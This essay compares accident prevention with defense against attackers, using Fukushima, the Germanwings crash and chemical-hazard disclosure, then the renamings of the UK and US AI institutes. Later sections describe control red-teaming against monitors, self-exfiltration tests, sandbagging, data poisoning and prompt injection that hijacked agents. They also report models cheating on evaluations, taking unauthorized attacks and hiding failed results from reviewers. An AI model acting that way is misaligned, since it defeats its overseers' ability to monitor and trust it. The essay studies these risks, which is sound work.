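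None of this shows that combining outages and attacks crowded out accident work. ENISA doesn't publish how its staff divide their time between the two, and Europe had no earlier accident agency whose work could have shrunk. The old telecom reporting duty produced 13 years of European accident records under a "security" label, because regulators applied that word to any serious outage. Under NIS2, those records are now part of a much larger set, in which attacks are more numerous and many reports list the cause as unknown.

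## When does defending against attackers also prevent accidents, and when does it cause them?

A measure against attackers can also prevent accidents, make them worse or have no effect on them. Engineers who study industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, sort the possibilities into four relations. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) compared methods for assessing the risks of accidents and attacks together. Later researchers often credit the survey's authors with the four relations, although two of those authors had already described the relations in 2010.

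A tank of toxic liquid at a chemical plant can illustrate all four relationships between accident prevention and security. An automatic valve that closes during a leak works only if hackers can't change its settings, so accident prevention requires security, which engineers call conditional dependency. A wall around the tank contains a spill whether a pipe burst or a saboteur cut it, which is mutual reinforcement. A locked gate that keeps intruders out but traps workers during a leak is a conflict, or antagonism. A handrail on the stairs and a camera on the fence are independent, because the handrail doesn't affect security and the camera doesn't affect accident prevention.

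The relation between preventing accidents and defending against attackers can change with the scenario. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) uses bowtie diagrams, which show the routes to a harmful event on one side and its consequences on the other. In its case study, the same events interacted very differently across scenarios. The analysis had to include consequences to identify reinforcement and conflict, but not dependency and independence. For example, a wall that contains spills prevents neither a burst pipe nor sabotage, and it helps against both only because they end in the same spill.

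### Fukushima and the plan for terrorists

In February 2002, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered nuclear plants to prepare for attacks like those of September 11. Section B.5.b of the order covered the loss of a large area of a plant to explosions or fire, for example after terrorists crashed an airliner into it. According to Asahi Shimbun's *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself*, guidance from 2006 required plants to keep portable batteries and compressed air, write procedures for operating vent valves and cooling systems by hand, and train operators to follow them. This equipment would be useful whether an attack or an accident had cut the power.

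On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. Just after midnight, the plant's director ordered staff to prepare to vent steam from reactor 1, but they did not get the valves open until 2:30 that afternoon, about an hour before a hydrogen explosion blew the building apart.

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), already knew about B.5.b. The Japan Times' *NRC briefed NISA on contingencies; Tepco in dark* (2012) reports that NISA officials visited the NRC for briefings in 2006 and 2008. The NRC gave them nothing in writing, did not let them take notes and forbade them to tell outsiders, including the companies that ran Japan's nuclear plants. NISA obeyed and did not even tell the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw anti-terrorist measures,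 according to *State secrets law raises concern about safety of nuclear power plants*.

Secrecy only partly explains why Japan did not adopt the measures. The order was secret in the United States too, but American plants had to follow it, and the NRC had told the people who needed to act on it. NISA officials told Asahi Shimbun that they had looked at ways to apply B.5.b but did not see a total power failure as an imminent threat. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) found that NISA had told plant operators they need not consider a total blackout because it was unlikely, and had then asked them to write the justification for ignoring it. The parliamentary inquiry blamed the regulators' resistance to foreign knowledge and pressure from the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which feared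 lawsuits and interruptions to its operations.

TEPCO could also have worked out much of B.5.b from public documents. In *How Did We Come to Know about B.5.b?* (2012), the company listed clues it had missed, including a 2006 report to the US Congress that recommended water sprays for damaged fuel pools, and a 2008 notice in the US government's official journal about a "loss of large area" requirement. This admission is more credible because TEPCO could more easily have blamed American secrecy.

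The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had passed the measures on and TEPCO had put them in place. But the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) cautions that without any electricity, operators have a few hours at most to restore cooling and monitoring, which may be too little time to connect backup batteries even if they are on site. The tsunami also washed away vehicles and heavy machinery, so portable equipment would have helped only if TEPCO had stored it out of the water's reach.

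TEPCO estimates that fuel damage began about 3 hours after the tsunami at reactor 1, 43 hours after it at reactor 3, and 76 hours after it at reactor 2. Reactors 2 and 3 lasted longer because some cooling kept running. B.5.b might therefore have come too late for reactor 1. It would have had a much better chance of preventing the other two meltdowns, since operators there had time but lacked equipment and practice.

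NISA had dismissed a blackout as improbable, while the NRC had planned for another airliner attack without knowing how likely one was. After the accident, a separate Japanese government inquiry, the Investigation Committee, recommended reasoning like the NRC's for natural disasters. Its *Wrap-up and Recommendations* called for preparing for disasters that could cause severe damage over a wide area, regardless of their probability. In US homeland security planning this approach had favored attacks, but at Fukushima it would have drawn attention to a neglected accident.

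The Fukushima accident probably also weakened the plant's defenses against attackers. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2016) infers this from the flooding, the loss of power and the brief evacuation of the team that controlled access to the site. Nobody is known to have taken advantage. The National Academies recommended separate, protected power supplies for security equipment, because fences and cameras that fail in an accident leave the plant open to sabotage when it is least able to cope.

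### The locked cockpit

After September 11, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors to stop hijackers. On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf used one to keep the captain out. BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016). About half a minute after the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100. He did not respond to the door buzzer, to calls or to violent blows on the door, which could withstand gunfire and grenade fragments. The plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps less than 11 minutes after the captain had left, killing all 150 people on board.

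This was an attack rather than an accident, if judged by intent. But the door also blocked an ordinary protection against accidents, a second pilot who can take over if the first becomes unable to fly. The co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, and the medical checks meant to keep unfit pilots out of the cockpit had relied on him to report it.

Regulators had considered some conflicts between the cockpit door and accident prevention, and adjusted the rules to deal with a sudden loss of cabin pressure, a pilot's collapse, a broken lock and access after a crash. They had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit, and BEA writes that a door "cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

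The proposed remedies create new problems. BEA considered fingerprint readers and keys that would let a pilot back in against the wishes of the person inside, but found that they would weaken security or add cost for little benefit. It also considered moving the door so that pilots could reach a toilet without leaving the secure area, but passengers would lose that toilet. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended keeping at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant could then open the door, but would also be one more person with access to the controls. Some pilots had also crashed planes deliberately despite having a colleague beside them.

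BEA considered attacks by passengers a greater danger than a repeat of the Germanwings crash, so it did not recommend changing the cockpit door. FlightGlobal reported that an EASA task force also saw no need for further immediate action on the locks and thought medical assessment had more room for improvement. They may well have been right, but nobody can measure how many hijackers the doors deterred.

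### Keeping accident scenarios from terrorists

Disclosing information about hazards can help prevent accidents, but it can also help attackers. US law requires plants that handle large amounts of very dangerous chemicals to estimate the harm an accidental release could cause off site, including how far a toxic cloud might travel and how many people live within its reach. Neighbors can use these worst-case scenarios to press a plant to store less of a chemical or switch to a safer one, but terrorists could also use them to choose a target.

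The EPA, the US environmental regulator, collects the scenarios. In August 1999, before the agency could put them on the internet, Congress restricted public access for a year. The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) required the government to assess, within that year, how much internet publication would increase the risk of terrorism and how much public disclosure encouraged plants to prevent accidents. In the House debate, supporters said the law would still inform residents about local plants "while at the same time protecting our national security" (Congressional Record).

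The EPA and Department of Justice then wrote the permanent rule together. Since August 2000, people have been able to read the scenarios in federal reading rooms and take notes, but not make copies. Each month they can look up ten plants anywhere in the country, as well as those that could affect the area where they live or work. These limits make it harder to compile a national list of the deadliest targets while still letting residents learn about their own risks. But residents are less likely to visit a reading room than to search online, and researchers cannot easily compare plants. How much this weakens accident prevention depends on how much public pressure was making plants safer.

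The trade-off between secrecy and learning from accidents also depends on how quickly people can remove the danger. Once plants have replaced a faulty valve, a published warning about it is of little use to a saboteur. But a town next to a chemical tank cannot move, so a map of the danger stays useful to an attacker as long as the tank is there.

Officials can also combine openness and secrecy by telling the people able to fix a problem, publishing the general lesson and withholding the details an attacker would need. Advisers to the NRA, the regulator that replaced NISA, have recommended something similar, with openness as the norm and secrecy for details that would reveal a vulnerability. The NRC may have erred by leaving Japanese plant operators out of the group it trusted with B.5.b. The NRC released part of the guidance in August 2011, five months after the accident.

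### Who has to see both sides?

Suppose a set of portable pumps costs 10 units and would prevent 6 units of accident damage and 7 units of attack damage. An agency that counts only one kind of damage will not buy them, but an agency that counts both will, for a net gain of 3 units.

Suppose a lock costs almost nothing and prevents 10 units of attack damage, but adds 15 units of accident damage. A security agency acting alone will install it, leaving the public worse off by 5 units. By contrast, separate agencies can judge the handrail and the fence camera without making a mistake. For independent measures like these, merging the agencies adds little beyond any savings on shared staff and equipment.

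Merging is a safer remedy for missed reinforcement than for conflict. If the merged agency gives attack damage three times the weight of accident damage, it will still buy the pumps, but it will also install the lock, because 3 × 10 is more than 15. For conflicts, the same people have to see both effects and weigh them fairly.

Two agencies can sometimes do this without merging, as the EPA and the Department of Justice did with the chemical scenarios. At US nuclear plants, a single licensed senior operator can approve suspending a security measure during an emergency if it interferes with protecting the public, but must restore it as soon as conditions permit.

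NISA's example is a reason not to expect too much from how a regulator is organized. Its officials worked for a safety regulator and had heard about a security measure that would also help in accidents, but they did not require it. The parliamentary inquiry attributed the wider failure partly to NISA's place inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and warned that "changing the names of institutions will not solve the problems."

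### Two examples from AI

All four relations apply to protecting a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. A thief who copies the weights can run the model outside the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, so both safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure. Some barriers also reinforce efforts to prevent loss of control. For example, a limit on how much data can leave a data center would slow both a thief and a model trying to copy itself elsewhere.

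Barriers designed only against outsiders fail, like a locked cockpit door, when the threat is already inside. They don't stop an AI agent that already has access to the company's computers, which is why Shah and colleagues recommend treating the model as an untrusted insider. Strict access rules can also hinder accident prevention if they stop outside researchers from examining the model's weights for signs of hidden misbehavior. Checking whether a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug has little to do with preventing theft, so an AI institute would gain more from having its security staff work with its loss-of-control researchers than with the people who check doses.

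Deciding whether to publish evaluation results is similar to deciding whether to publish chemical scenarios. Suppose an institute finds that an AI agent sometimes deletes files it should keep. Publishing this helps every company that uses such agents and gives attackers very little. If the institute instead finds a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards, publishing the exact wording would help attackers until the developer fixes the problem. The institute could tell the developer first, then other developers whose models might have the same weakness, and later publish the general finding.

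A gap in the software that monitors AI agents is a harder case. Other developers need to know about it to check their own monitors, but a hacker could exploit it, and a later model might learn about it from published text in its training data. Someone who thinks only about accidents might publish too much, while a focus on attackers alone might lead someone to withhold the deleted files along with the dangerous phrase. Halting publications, as the US center did, reduces the risk of publishing too much but can keep accident findings from companies that the institute does not brief privately.

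## What changed at the UK AI institute when "Safety" became "Security"?

The UK institute worked on both accidents and attackers for more than a year before the government took "safety" out of its name. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the institute, set out its mission in the founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The department told it to minimize "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and put both safety and security in scope.

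The institute's early evaluations were to cover four subjects. Two concerned adversaries. Evaluators would test how much a model could help people hack, make chemical weapons or spread disinformation, and whether such people could get past its safeguards. The third subject was loss of control, including whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to stop it. The fourth was societal impacts, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and damage to democracy. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

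On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference.

### "Won't change" and "will not focus"

In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". But the same release stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Both statements can be true only if the institute was not already focusing on those subjects.

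That became the official position. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". A department spokesperson quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* went further, saying that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities".

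The founding paper contradicts this on bias. In it, the department listed "biased outputs and reasoning" under "Evaluation priorities" and suggested that the institute might develop ways to search training data for bias. Those priorities also included disinformation and trust in institutions, but not freedom of speech.

The official position fits the institute's actual work better than it fits the government's instructions to the institute. In February 2024, *AI Safety Institute*, the third progress report by the institute's chair (Hogarth, 2024), still listed societal impacts as one of four areas for testing. But it described them as how AI systems affect their users and what tasks people use them for, and did not mention bias. Judging by titles and summaries, none of the 25 posts on the institute's blog from the year before the renaming was mainly about bias. The institute may have done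 unpublished work on bias, but its attention to the subject seems to have faded well before Kyle excluded it.

Kyle (2025) also told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that his department was addressing bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports solutions to bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which checks that organizations adopt AI responsibly. He did not say that either program would test frontier models before release, as the institute does. Moving the work on bias elsewhere in the department therefore kept some of it going but gave up a chance to find problems before a model reached the public.

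This was the critics' main worry. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's social effects, told The Independent that a narrower remit could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that security and transparency reinforce each other, and that if a government takes no interest in the data used to train models, the largest internet platforms will decide what is used.

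Hogarth had presented the change differently in the UK government press release, saying the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". His progress report partly supports this. Two of its four testing areas, misuse and safeguards, were about adversaries, but autonomous systems and societal impacts were not.

### Was it a merger?

The institute was already responsible for both accident prevention and adversary defense when Kyle renamed it, so the change did not merge the two missions. It kept its staff and parent department. It had also had links to the security services from the beginning. In September 2023, when it was still a government taskforce, the institute reported that it had recruited an advisory board of national security and machine learning leaders in its first 11 weeks.

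Besides changing the name, Kyle added a criminal misuse team and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. The press release emphasized work with defense scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. All of this strengthened adversary defense. Excluding bias narrowed the third category, societal harms.

The government's instructions on loss of control were less consistent. Its press release listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, but did not mention loss of control. Kyle, however, told Onwurah that risks might also come "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them. He repeated this in his statement to Parliament. So if loss-of-control research later shrank, it was not because the minister ordered it.

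### Evaluations before and after

In May 2025, less than three months after the renaming, the institute published a full list of its research teams in *Our Research Agenda*. The table compares that list with the earlier plans.

| Type of harm | Founding paper, November 2023 | Progress report, February 2024 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biology and chemistry, disinformation, weak safeguards | Cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, safeguards | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, safeguards |
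| Loss of control | Deception, self-copying, resistance to human intervention | Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems, control, alignment |
| Societal harms | Bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, democracy | Effects on users, tasks people use AI for | Human influence, societal resilience |

The institute's work on loss of control grew from one area of testing into three areas of research. The autonomous systems team tests whether models could escape human control. The control team looks for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to, for example by having another model monitor it. The alignment team works on making models that do not try to do harm.

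The institute uses similar methods to test for misuse and for loss of control. To find out whether an AI system could spread across the internet, the autonomous systems team broke that ability into smaller ones and built 50 tasks on simulated websites and networks. In one task, the system must copy out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a monitoring model noticing. The cyber team had more than 80 automated tests of hacking skills, and had experts work with a model to see how much it could do. The criminal misuse team asked models for help with crimes such as embezzling from an employer without alerting the auditors. It reworded or repeated each request many times, and another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these tests covered only text and single requests, so they did not measure what a criminal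 could get by continuing to ask.

The AI Security Institute's blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, gives a rough measure of what it has published, with 97 posts from February 2024 to October 26, 2026. The table below counts each post under one subject, based on its title and summary. Misuse covers hacking, weapons, crime and attempts to defeat safeguards. Loss of control covers deception, sabotage, escapes from test environments, unsanctioned actions and alignment. Societal harms covers influence on users and effects on work and society. The last row covers posts about partnerships, tools, general methods or several risks at once.

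| Main subject | February 2024 to the renaming | Rest of 2025 | 2026 to October 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Societal harms | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Other or several | 18 | 13 | 14 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 41 |

Posts on loss of control rose from two in the year before the renaming to 18 in the 20 months after it, and posts on misuse rose almost identically. Some posts could fit a different category, but moving the three most doubtful, on cheating in tests and on what AI agents do inside test environments, would still leave 15 on loss of control.

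Shares are harder to compare because only seven of the early posts had a single subject. Many of the others covered several, such as a May 2024 update on tests of hacking, chemistry, biology and AI agents. It is also hard to tell from a post how many people worked on it. Most importantly, the count probably understates security work. The institute wrote in its agenda that its work was too sensitive to publish the full scope of its methods, and it left out the details of its dual-use science, which covers abilities that could help both researchers and weapon makers. The blog is therefore good evidence that loss-of-control research grew, but not that it kept its share of the institute's time.

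Misuse work itself changed more sharply. None of the seven misuse posts from the rest of 2025 mainly measured how well models could hack, but seven of the 12 from 2026 did. This fits the theory that agencies favor work with clear results, since hacking tests produce scores and trends. For example, the institute could report that the length of hacking tasks models complete on their own was doubling every few months. But models were also becoming much better at hacking, which would have been a good reason to test it whatever the institute was called.

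The hacking tests also produced evidence about loss of control. In July 2026 the institute reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust) without authorization. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pursued such unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

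In this case, work on one mission helped the other, as supporters of merged agencies would expect. Evaluators measuring what a hacker could do with a model also learned what the model might do without being told to. But the accident came from the test itself, and the institute has since changed the security of its test environments. An agency that tests dangerous abilities for security also needs to prevent accidents in its own work.

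The institute also depends on companies for early access to their models, and losing it would hurt both accident prevention and adversary defense. On September 25, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not let the institute test their new models, and that Anthropic had already declined once within the past month. Three days later, the institute published its GPT-6 Astra results, so it had not lost all access to OpenAI's models.

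### Who works there

The clearest staffing change was the criminal misuse team, which works with the Home office, the UK's interior ministry. The team designs its threat models with police and national security officials.

As of mid-2026, the AI Security Institute listed Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as its interim director. Most of its other leaders had come from AI companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had led alignment research at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, was an Oxford neuroscientist hired to lead the institute's work on societal impacts. Both had joined by February 2024, before the name changed. This continuity fits Wilson's view that an organization's culture changes slowly, and it may help explain why alignment research survived.

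The institute's leadership changed again after Beaumont's appointment, and by November 2026 its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair. She did so because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), so her move is not evidence of a change in priorities.

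The institute grew from more than 30 technical staff in May 2024 to more than 100 by 2026, so it could have added loss-of-control staff even if their share fell. The totals do not show how many people worked on each mission.

Job advertisements give a better idea of how the two groups of specialists mix. In one, the AI Security Institute was recruiting for a new team to study how AI agents could cause harm, including through loss of control. It wrote that risk models for these harms were far less developed than those for cybersecurity or for chemical and biological weapons. To improve them, the team would draw on expertise from inside government, "especially the national security community". Security specialists would therefore be working on loss of control, which critics of a security mandate might expect them to displace. They may bring habits from studying human enemies, which would be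 more useful for studying a model that hides its actions than one that makes mistakes.

Security jobs were not new in 2025 either. In February 2024 Hogarth had advertised for people to lead the cyber and safeguards teams.

### How the institute pictures the danger

The institute kept working on loss of control but often described it in security terms. In the May 2025 agenda, it defined the risk from autonomous systems as misuse "escalating out of control" or systems taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Only the first requires a human adversary. Through its Alignment Project, a grant program, the institute asks for ways to stop AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security", according to its *Our priority research areas*.

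The research behind these definitions still uses methods from accident prevention. The autonomous systems team adapts two from nuclear power and aviation. In one, fault tree analysis, engineers start with an outcome they want to avoid and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In the other, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they look for accidents that can happen when people and machines interact badly, even if no part breaks.

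The control team works more like a security team. In its exercises, a red team plays the attacker by making an AI system try to get past the monitors watching it. The institute sketched how a company might use such an exercise to argue that an AI agent would not leak sensitive data. The company would have to show that the red team drew out the agent's full abilities, that the protections work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that it extrapolated cautiously from the test results. The first claim would fail if the agent deliberately performed badly in the test, so the institute is also studying ways to detect this behavior, known as sandbagging.

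Alignment research grew after the renaming. Less than four weeks later, on March 11, 2025, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* set out plans to work on solutions to both misuse and loss of control. The institute wrote in a post accompanying its May agenda that no known technical protection is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its alignment team started with honesty, partly because a system that deceives its overseers could hide other dangers from them. By February 2026, the Alignment Project had £27 million from the institute and its partners and had chosen 60 projects to fund.

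The institute's work on societal harms narrowed but did not end. The May 2025 agenda has no team for bias or discrimination, but the human influence team studies how AI can persuade people, deceive them or form emotional bonds with them. In September 2025, the institute published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters, and that December it published one on AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. It therefore still studies misinformation, which Sunak had mentioned together with bias in 2023. Birtwistle was right that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope, but the wider loss he feared happened only in part.

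The institute treats training data, Dudfield's concern, mainly as a security problem. In October 2025 it reported on research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute into how attackers could plant harmful behavior in a model by tampering with its training data. The research does not address whose data companies use or what biases that data contains.

The societal resilience team, new in 2025, covers some accidents that the other teams could miss. Its subjects include overreliance on AI, unreliable answers that endanger people's health, and markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact. Overreliance could lead to the passive form of loss of control. Even so, the institute seems to publish more work on AI systems that act against their users or developers than on ordinary malfunctions. A biased hiring tool or a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a drug is unlikely to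 meet the institute's test, which is severe and widespread harm or a threat to national security.

### The letter of November 2026

The strongest evidence that the institute still warned about loss of control after its renaming is a letter from its directors to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, dated November 29, 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) were worried about AI companies using AI to build their next models. They thought AI might gain abilities faster than people learn to supervise and control it, though they were far from certain.

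The directors also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the evidence. By Anthropic's figures, the share of its research and development led by AI rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85 percent of runs it suspected that it was being tested.

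On November 30 the AI Security Institute published a *Technical primer* to accompany the letter. The *Technical primer* describes a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces still better AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when no human needs to take part. The primer links the loop to both of the institute's missions. Faster progress could lead sooner to the abilities needed for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave less time to test safeguards. As AI systems do more of the work, each generation also has more influence over the next.

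Burnham read out parts of the letter that day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham said humans had to remain in control of AI and proposed four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage risks. And AI should be a force for good, which includes keeping powerful models away from "bad actors".

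Burnham also gave the institute the task of publishing details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in December, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The letter brought loss of control to the prime minister's attention, and he then asked the institute to do more about it. However, a letter takes little effort to write and does not show how the institute divides its staff.

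Adversaries got just as much attention that day. Burnham told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A recent attack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of cyber defenses across government.

The two missions also share the new money. The institute had £66 million a year as of mid-2026. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and local councils. This adds to £200 million from the last spending review. The office does not say how much will go to the institute. If most of the new money pays for cyber defense, research on loss of control could get a larger budget and still make up a smaller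 share of government spending on AI risks.

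## What changed at the US AI center when it lost the word "Safety"?

The US AI Safety Institute was working on national security before the Trump administration renamed it. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In November 2024, under President Biden, the institute formed and chaired a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests and assess national security risks together, partly to keep adversaries from misusing American AI.

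The institute's advice to developers also dealt with adversaries. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a letter from a trade association of software and information companies, responds to the institute's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. But the institute had other interests. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that the institute aimed to reduce the risks of AI models, with a focus on watermarks that distinguish synthetic from real content.

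### The task list of June 2025

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most of the tasks he gave the center concerned national security, even though he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The table compares the task force's subjects with those in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

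| Subject | TRAINS, November 2024 | Center's tasks, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Named | Named |
| Biological and chemical dangers | Named | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological security | Named | Not named |
| Critical infrastructure | Named | Not named |
| Conventional military capabilities | Named | Not named |
| Flaws and backdoors in adversaries' AI | Not named | Named |
| Use of foreign AI and international competition | Not named | Named |
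| Loss of control | Not named | Not named |

The omission of three subjects from the 2025 list probably matters little. The center introduced the listed risks with "such as", so they were only examples, and it kept running the task force, which had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. Loss of control appears in neither column, so its absence in 2025 is weak evidence of a change, especially since the task force was only one part of the old institute's work.

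The clearest addition to the center's work was foreign AI. Lutnick told the center to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people use foreign AI, and look for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system) and other "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' models. These instructions concern behavior that a rival country may have planted. Loss-of-control researchers also look for hidden behavior, but they include behavior that an American model may have picked up in training without anyone intending it.

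The center was also to focus on "demonstrable risks". This fits the theory that agencies favor work with measurable results. The word "demonstrable" could have discouraged research on loss of control without anyone ordering it to stop.

Lutnick also made the center the AI industry's main contact in the government and told it to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The center therefore has to help the companies whose models it tests, a combination of roles that Carrigan linked to worse performance. The UK institute did not get a comparable task when it was renamed.

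### Why the center now has "super intelligence" in its name

By October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name is weak evidence about its priorities, because Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

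Agencies with very different missions made the same switch. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal documents and recordings to show how NASA was hurrying to change its communications and computer systems. The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center, the name used in an October press release (NSA, 2026). NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's general web page on AI under a new title. The new name did not signal a change of mission at the US AI center, since NASA was adopting the same wording.

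### What the center found in Chinese models

The center's best-known published evaluations are part of its assigned work on foreign AI. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35 percent less to run, on average, for similar performance.

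The study also tested security. In one test, evaluators hid malicious instructions in the material an AI agent was working with, to see whether they could divert it from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment. When evaluators used a common trick for getting past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

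A third test counted how often the models repeated false or misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party, and DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the others. Political bias was thus being evaluated again, but now in a foreign adversary's models. Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". The results may well be right, since the gaps are large, but an agency whose secretary wants a particular winner needs to be especially open about its methods.

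The center was more open in its next DeepSeek study. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, explains that the evaluators committed to their benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly. Some tasks were not public, which made it harder for developers to train on them.

To combine the results, the evaluators borrowed a method that psychologists use to score exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

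p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The evaluators chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They then converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
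|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
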